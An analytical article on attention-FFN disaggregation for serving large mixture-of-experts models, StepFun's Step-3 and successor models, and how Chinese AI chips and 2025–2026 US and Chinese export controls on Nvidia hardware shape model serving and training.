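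Qiu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AFD-Ledger*, asked whether AFD or an ordinary arrangement serves more users on a fixed budget. Their main point is that a GPU devoted to the FFN stores no conversation data. In one example with 72 H200s, AFD raised the FFN's use of the chips' arithmetic capacity from 28 to 84 percent, but total output was 29 percent lower than under the best ordinary arrangement. They also calculated the best version of each method in 36 settings with identical chips. AFD did better in seven, all with Qwen3-235B and none with DeepSeek-V3.2.

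Those settings put AFD at a disadvantage. Prompts were only 1,000 or 4,000 tokens long, and the time limits ranged from 6 to 20 milliseconds per token, compared with StepFun's 50. AFD did better in some cases with two kinds of chip. Using H200s for attention and cheaper A100s for the experts gave DeepSeek-V3.2 up to 1.8 times the output of the best ordinary arrangement, but under another budget and time limit the same pair gave less than half the output of the best ordinary arrangement. *When Does Disaggregation Pay* (2026), a simulation study from the same month, similarly finds that separating attention from the FFN improves on separating prefill from decoding only if the two parts can run on really different chips. StepFun had proposed such a mixture, with H20s for attention and H800s for the FFN, but its speed test used only Hopper GPUs.

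Qiu and colleagues also tested AFD in a real system on Huawei hardware, serving LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, on 160 Ascend 910C cards, with 128 for attention and 32 for the FFN. They tested contexts from 32,000 to 120,000 tokens. Ordinary serving was faster at the short end of that range and AFD at the long end. This shows that AFD can be faster than ordinary serving on Huawei chips, although the 910C cards were part of a superpod and LongCat is a different model from Step-3.

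The most direct measurements come from *FastAFD* (November 2026), a University of California, San Diego study by Fu, Zhang and colleagues. They built an AFD system for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs with very fast links, and tuned EP separately for each test. Counting every GPU, AFD ran at 0.99 to 1.17 times the speed of EP. MiniMax-M2.5, whose experts need little computation, gained almost nothing. Qwen3-235B gained between 6 and 17 percent, and the gain grew with context length.

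The same system was 1.3 to 2.4 times as fast as EP confined to a single four-GPU server, so a weak baseline can make AFD look much better than it is. "AFD-Ledger", the more sceptical study, had calculated that an early version of FastAFD would be 0.99 times as fast as well-tuned EP for Qwen3-235B at 8K. Fu and colleagues measured 1.10, so the "AFD-Ledger" model was somewhat too pessimistic in this case.

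Fu and colleagues break AFD's speed relative to EP into three factors:

*speedup* = *batch gain* × *overlap gain* × *r* / (*r* + 1)

The batch gain comes from attention GPUs having room for more conversations because they hold no experts. The overlap gain comes from running the FFN for one part of the batch while attention processes another. The last factor accounts for the GPUs given to the FFN, where *r* is the number of attention servers per FFN server. For Qwen3-235B at 16K, the two gains multiply to 1.28. With 11 attention servers per FFN server, the last factor is 0.92, so the product of all three is 1.17.

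In StepFun's 4K test of Step-3, *r* was 1, so half of the GPUs held no conversations. By the formula, the two gains together would have to exceed 2 for AFD to be the better option. The threshold falls to 1.5 at 8K, and to 1.13 with the 16 attention servers and two FFN servers that StepFun suggested for 32K contexts. AFD is therefore most promising for Step-3 with long contexts, but neither Fu and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues tested the model.

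In July 2026, the vLLM project, which makes a widely used program for serving models, announced an experimental AFD plugin for Nvidia and Ascend chips (vLLM, 2026). According to Fu and colleagues, Nvidia is building AFD into its Vera Rubin platform, with the experts running on separate Groq accelerators.

### What StepFun kept in its later models

StepFun dropped MFA from Step 3.5 Flash, which it released in February 2026. The newer model has 196 billion parameters and uses 11 billion per token. It uses grouped-query attention with eight key-value heads. Of its 45 layers, 12 attend to the whole context, and the other 33 use sliding-window attention over the last 512 tokens.

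The full-attention layers perform only 16 operations per byte of an 8-bit cache, compared with 128 in Step-3, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time while data loads from memory. StepFun chose this deliberately because its priority had shifted to the speed of each answer, since an AI agent may need many steps in a row to finish a task. Three small modules predict upcoming tokens, and the idle units can check those predictions. The eight key-value heads also divide evenly among the eight GPUs of a standard server.

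StepFun also changed its plan for serving the model. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes deployment with expert parallelism (EP), and StepFun added a training rule to balance the load between groups of experts. Wang and colleagues had warned that mixing fast and slow attention layers would leave gaps in an attention-FFN disaggregation (AFD) pipeline, and Step 3.5 Flash mixes the two.

Step 3.5 Flash still meets StepFun's sparsity limit at 50 milliseconds per token, but the limit depends on the time allowed. Counting the shared expert, the model uses nine of 289 experts, so *S* is 0.031. That is well below the minimum of 0.058 that Wang and colleagues calculated for Step-3 on H800s, but the minimum also varies with the size of the model. Step 3.5 Flash represents each token with 4,096 numbers, according to NVIDIA's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a page about the model, while Step-3 uses 7,168. Step 3.5 Flash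 also has fewer layers, which leaves more time for each. With these numbers, the formula gives a minimum of about 0.025, or 0.031 at the network speed that StepFun cited from real tests.

But StepFun runs it much faster than that, reporting about 170 tokens per second in the model's first week on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. With three guessed tokens, each pass through the model yields at most four, so a pass can take no longer than about 24 milliseconds. The minimum then rises to about 0.05. A model below the minimum still works but leaves some of the chips' computing power unused, which StepFun apparently accepted in exchange for speed.

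The newer model is also much better at programming. It scored 86.4 on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025, compared with 67.1 for Step-3, while using less than a third as many parameters per token. StepFun restored image input to the line in May 2026 with Step 3.7 Flash, whose text model is based on Step 3.5 Flash, according to NVIDIA (2026).

StepFun's current flagship is Step 5, dated 1 December 2026. It has about 600 billion parameters and uses about 27 billion of them per token, or 4.5 percent, compared with 12 percent for Step-3.

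## Chinese chips and export controls, July 2025 to December 2026

StepFun presented Step-3 in July 2025 as the start of a wider effort, though it soon moved away from much of the model's design. On the day it announced the model, it launched the Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance. Li names nine founding members. Seven make AI chips: Huawei (the Ascend line), Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren, MetaX, Enflame and Iluvatar CoreX. The other two, Infinigence AI and SiliconFlow, run platforms for using AI models.

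The alliance's stated aim was for model and chip companies to work together to bring large models into use faster. Mo, in *Chinese AI firms form alliances to reduce US tech dependence*, presented it as a response to US restrictions on Nvidia's advanced chips, and TechNode reported that its members would optimise Step-3 for Chinese hardware.

Huawei's Ascend was the first of the members' chips to run Step-3. MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame had early versions running by 25 July, and the other chipmakers were still adapting theirs. Li gives no speeds or chip counts, so it is unclear whether the model ran fast enough on these chips to serve customers.

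Splitting attention from the FFN on these chips needed more work. StepFun designed its communication library, StepMesh, so that developers could add a new type of chip by supplying a few basic functions, such as memory allocation. But in its release post, StepFun described support for accelerators other than GPUs as ongoing work. In theory, the 910B is strong enough. Wang and colleagues calculated that Step-3's FFN would need 48 of Nvidia's L20 cards to meet the target of 50 milliseconds per token, if each card read weights at half its peak memory speed. The same method gives 24 cards for the 910B.

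Tom's Hardware's *China forms AI alliances to cut U.S. tech reliance* said it was too early to judge what the alliance could achieve. It expected shared interfaces and model formats rather than a single low-level software system, because the members' chips have different architectures. Some shared software has since appeared, but from other groups. FlagOS, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, connects 35 chips from 21 makers, according to Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, published in the state-run Global Times. Five of the alliance's chipmakers showed large clusters at Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, typically labelled as ready for particular models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and MiniMax, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.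 None of these accounts credits the alliance with anything beyond the versions of Step-3 that its members had running or in progress at launch.

### The claim of 300 percent efficiency

At launch, StepFun said that Step-3 reached up to 300 percent of DeepSeek R1's inference efficiency. Neither its release post nor its technical paper includes this figure or specifies the chip, context length or baseline it refers to.

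The paper contains figures that closely match the claim. StepFun calculates that on a 910B with a 32K context, attention costs $0.407 per million tokens for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture as R1, and $0.133 for Step-3, a ratio of 3.06. If the claim comes from this comparison, it counts only attention. Including the FFN reduces the ratio to 2.6, or to 1.9 with an 8K context.

One measured result is also in this range. On Nvidia's H20 with a 32K context, DeepSeek-V3's attention layer took 3.3 times as long as Step-3's. This measurement also excludes the FFN, and the H20 is not a Chinese chip.

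No published test on Chinese hardware supports the claim. In its release post, StepFun promises efficiency on "both flagship and low-end accelerators" but, as in the paper, gives speeds only for Nvidia chips. Neither document names the chips StepFun used to train Step-3. The release post mentions in-house clusters of CPUs and GPUs, but only for processing the training documents.

### Do models for weaker chips undermine export controls?

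Analysts have argued about this for Chinese AI in general, and applying their arguments to Step-3 is an inference.

According to Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, critics of the controls argue that Chinese companies have responded by doing exactly what the controls were supposed to prevent: training abroad, linking many weaker chips together and making algorithms more efficient. They add that successful workarounds will remain even if Washington revises its rules. Liu Dingding, a Chinese industry analyst quoted in the Global Times, says that tighter US restrictions make domestic computing more important, and that cooperation between model developers and chipmakers is making Chinese hardware more practical (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model*). Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, accepts that relying on domestic suppliers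 may slow Chinese labs down but sees the country building its own complete supply chain (Shen, 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*).

Step-3 fits this argument well, at least in theory. An export ban does less harm if the substitute costs little more to use. StepFun calculates that, with a 32K context, Step-3 would be 12 percent cheaper to run on 910Bs than on H800s. Graylin also notes that linking thousands of weaker chips helps with training but is much less effective at lowering the cost of each generated token. Step-3 is designed to lower that cost.

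Supporters of the controls reply that the policy is intended to leave China with weaker chips and make labs spend engineering time adapting to them. Graylin reports that they also cite congressional projections that China will not produce an equivalent of Nvidia's H200 until 2028, which suggests that the policy is delaying China's chip development.

StepFun's figures suggest two further objections. First, cheaper decoding does not supply the computing power needed for pretraining, and Step-3's pretraining takes more computing power per token than that of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. Second, the design also saves money on Nvidia chips. StepFun calculates that the cheapest setup for Step-3 at a 32K context length uses Nvidia's H20s and H800s, and that running the model on Huawei's 910Bs costs 30 percent more. According to Fu and colleagues, Nvidia itself plans to use the same split between attention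 and feed-forward layers.

The objection about training is weaker for reinforcement learning, because more efficient decoding speeds it up directly. Paul Triolo, Graylin's colleague, expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to Huawei's chips first. He expects them to move their main pretraining only once Huawei's newest system has proved reliable or Nvidia chips become too risky to depend on.

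### Serving models on Huawei's chips

Huawei has tried splitting attention from the experts on a much larger scale than StepFun reported. Its xDeepServe team describes the system in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). A CloudMatrix384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips with very fast links. According to Mo, the US research firm SemiAnalysis found that the CloudMatrix384 outperforms Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 on some measures by using more chips.

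Each 910C has two dies, or pieces of silicon. To run DeepSeek-R1, Huawei assigned 480 of the 768 dies to attention and 288 to the experts. The attention dies form three groups that take turns exchanging data with the expert dies, which process one group's data while the other groups compute attention. The system generated 2,400 tokens per second per chip, at about 50 milliseconds per token.

Huawei reached the same speed per chip without the split, on 144 chips. The speeds matched because both setups handled an average of 60 conversations per die. With the split, each attention die handled 96, but only five-eighths of the dies handled any. Both tests used prompts and answers of 2,000 tokens each, and splitting tends to help more with longer contexts.

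These results also weaken the case that Chinese chips need a model like Step-3. DeepSeek-R1 uses the attention design that Wang and colleagues consider badly suited to Huawei's hardware, yet the model's speed per 910C was close to DeepSeek's own figure for the H800. The comparison is rough because Huawei used shorter contexts and multi-token prediction, with about 90 percent of guesses accepted. Still, Huawei made DeepSeek's model run fast by improving the hardware and software around it.

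The 910C is stronger than the 910B in StepFun's calculations. Huawei's commercial service uses 910Bs only for prefill and runs all decoding on 910Cs, because decoding needs their fast links to meet a target of 35 milliseconds per token. StepFun's formula is consistent with this choice. At 35 milliseconds, the minimum MoE sparsity for a 910B rises from 0.034 to about 0.049. DeepSeek's models, at 0.035, fall below this minimum, but Step-3 is above it at 0.08. Step-3 might therefore decode well on 910Bs where DeepSeek's models would not, but StepFun has published no such test.

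Shen reported that Chinese companies were widely using domestic chips for inference by mid-2026. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve models on Ascend chips. Chi and Xu report that, with prompts averaging 98,000 tokens, the system took a median of 277 milliseconds to produce the first token and then generated 138 tokens per second for a single user. One card brought in about 118 yuan ($17.60) of revenue an hour at off-peak prices, but the article doesn't give running costs.

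### Training on Chinese chips

Training has moved to Chinese chips more slowly. In June 2026, Shen wrote that none of China's top models was known to have had its pretraining on domestic chips, though more labs were experimenting with it. Reports from 2026 describe several such efforts:

| Model | Developer or team | Work done on Chinese chips | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat 2.0 | Meituan | Full training, completed in June 2026 | Cluster of 50,000 cards |
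| GLM-5.2 (one version) | Zhipu | Training | Huawei Ascend |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Team led by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute | Post-training only | Ascend 910C |
| Seed-OSS series | ByteDance | Pretraining | Domestic chips, type not given |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | All stages | 8,192 Ascend 910C chips |

The GLM-5.2 entry comes from Triolo and the others from the Global Times, which has an obvious interest in the success of Chinese chips. Even so, the list shows that large-scale training on them is possible. Xing4.1-Preview, with 285 billion parameters, is nearly as large as Step-3. China Telecom and Huawei raised its training speed by 15 to 30 percent by improving the training software and adapting the model's architecture to Ascend chips, which are strong in overall computing power but weaker at vector operations. StepFun had matched its model to the hardware for decoding, and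 the same approach now helps with training.

The most advanced models still depend largely on Nvidia. At the July 2026 conference, people in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. One called them "less than H100", referring to the chip Nvidia launched in 2022. Graylin reports that frontier training relies mostly on Nvidia Blackwell-class hardware, which Chinese labs reach through partners abroad. Triolo mentions an allegation that Moonshot used Blackwell chips in South-East Asia.

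Huawei's answer is the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 of its newer Ascend 950 chips. Huawei showed it at the conference but had scheduled the full version for the last quarter of 2026. Triolo thinks it could change the situation once leading developers have tested it. He expects the first users to be state-backed companies and Huawei itself, rather than independent labs with reliable access to Nvidia chips.

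MiniMax's experience suggests that efficient design cannot fully make up for a shortage of computing power. On 6 December 2026 its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the company's new M4 model a score of 50 out of 100 and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it. The team had already redesigned the whole system around the shortage. M4's sparse attention uses only about 0.2 percent of the data in the calculation, and the model uses solid-state drives directly in computation. Yan said the model's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months.

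MiniMax therefore went further than StepFun in designing around scarce hardware, and still ran short of it. This supports the view that the controls continue to hold Chinese labs back, although the shortage also pushed MiniMax into the kind of adaptation critics of the controls predicted. Graylin similarly argues that the policy as a whole does hinder work at the frontier, but that tightening it further would now achieve less because Chinese companies have learned to adapt.

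### Nvidia sales to China in late 2026

The US and Chinese governments both now limit sales of Nvidia's chips in China. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), applicants must show that the exports will not reduce supply to US customers, that the Chinese buyers have compliance and screening procedures, and that the chips have passed independent testing in the United States.

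That article's records, which a House committee released in November, cover December 2025 to May 2026. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips and the bureau approved more than 879,000, including 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The tables, dated 11 May, mark these transactions as "Approved, not shipped". In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. But on 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

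Beijing also requires Chinese companies to get its permission to buy H200s, stating how many they want and why, and the total could stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips Washington licenses for each company must stay outside mainland China.

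In *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), analysts say Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still pursuing self-sufficiency. If they are right, the Chinese government also thinks training is where domestic chips fall short.

It is unclear whether H200 sales are continuing. On 20 November EconoTimes relayed a report that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips to China despite holding some licences. US policy could also tighten again. In July, Graylin was watching a proposed amendment to the 2027 defence bill that would write stricter limits on AI chip exports into law.
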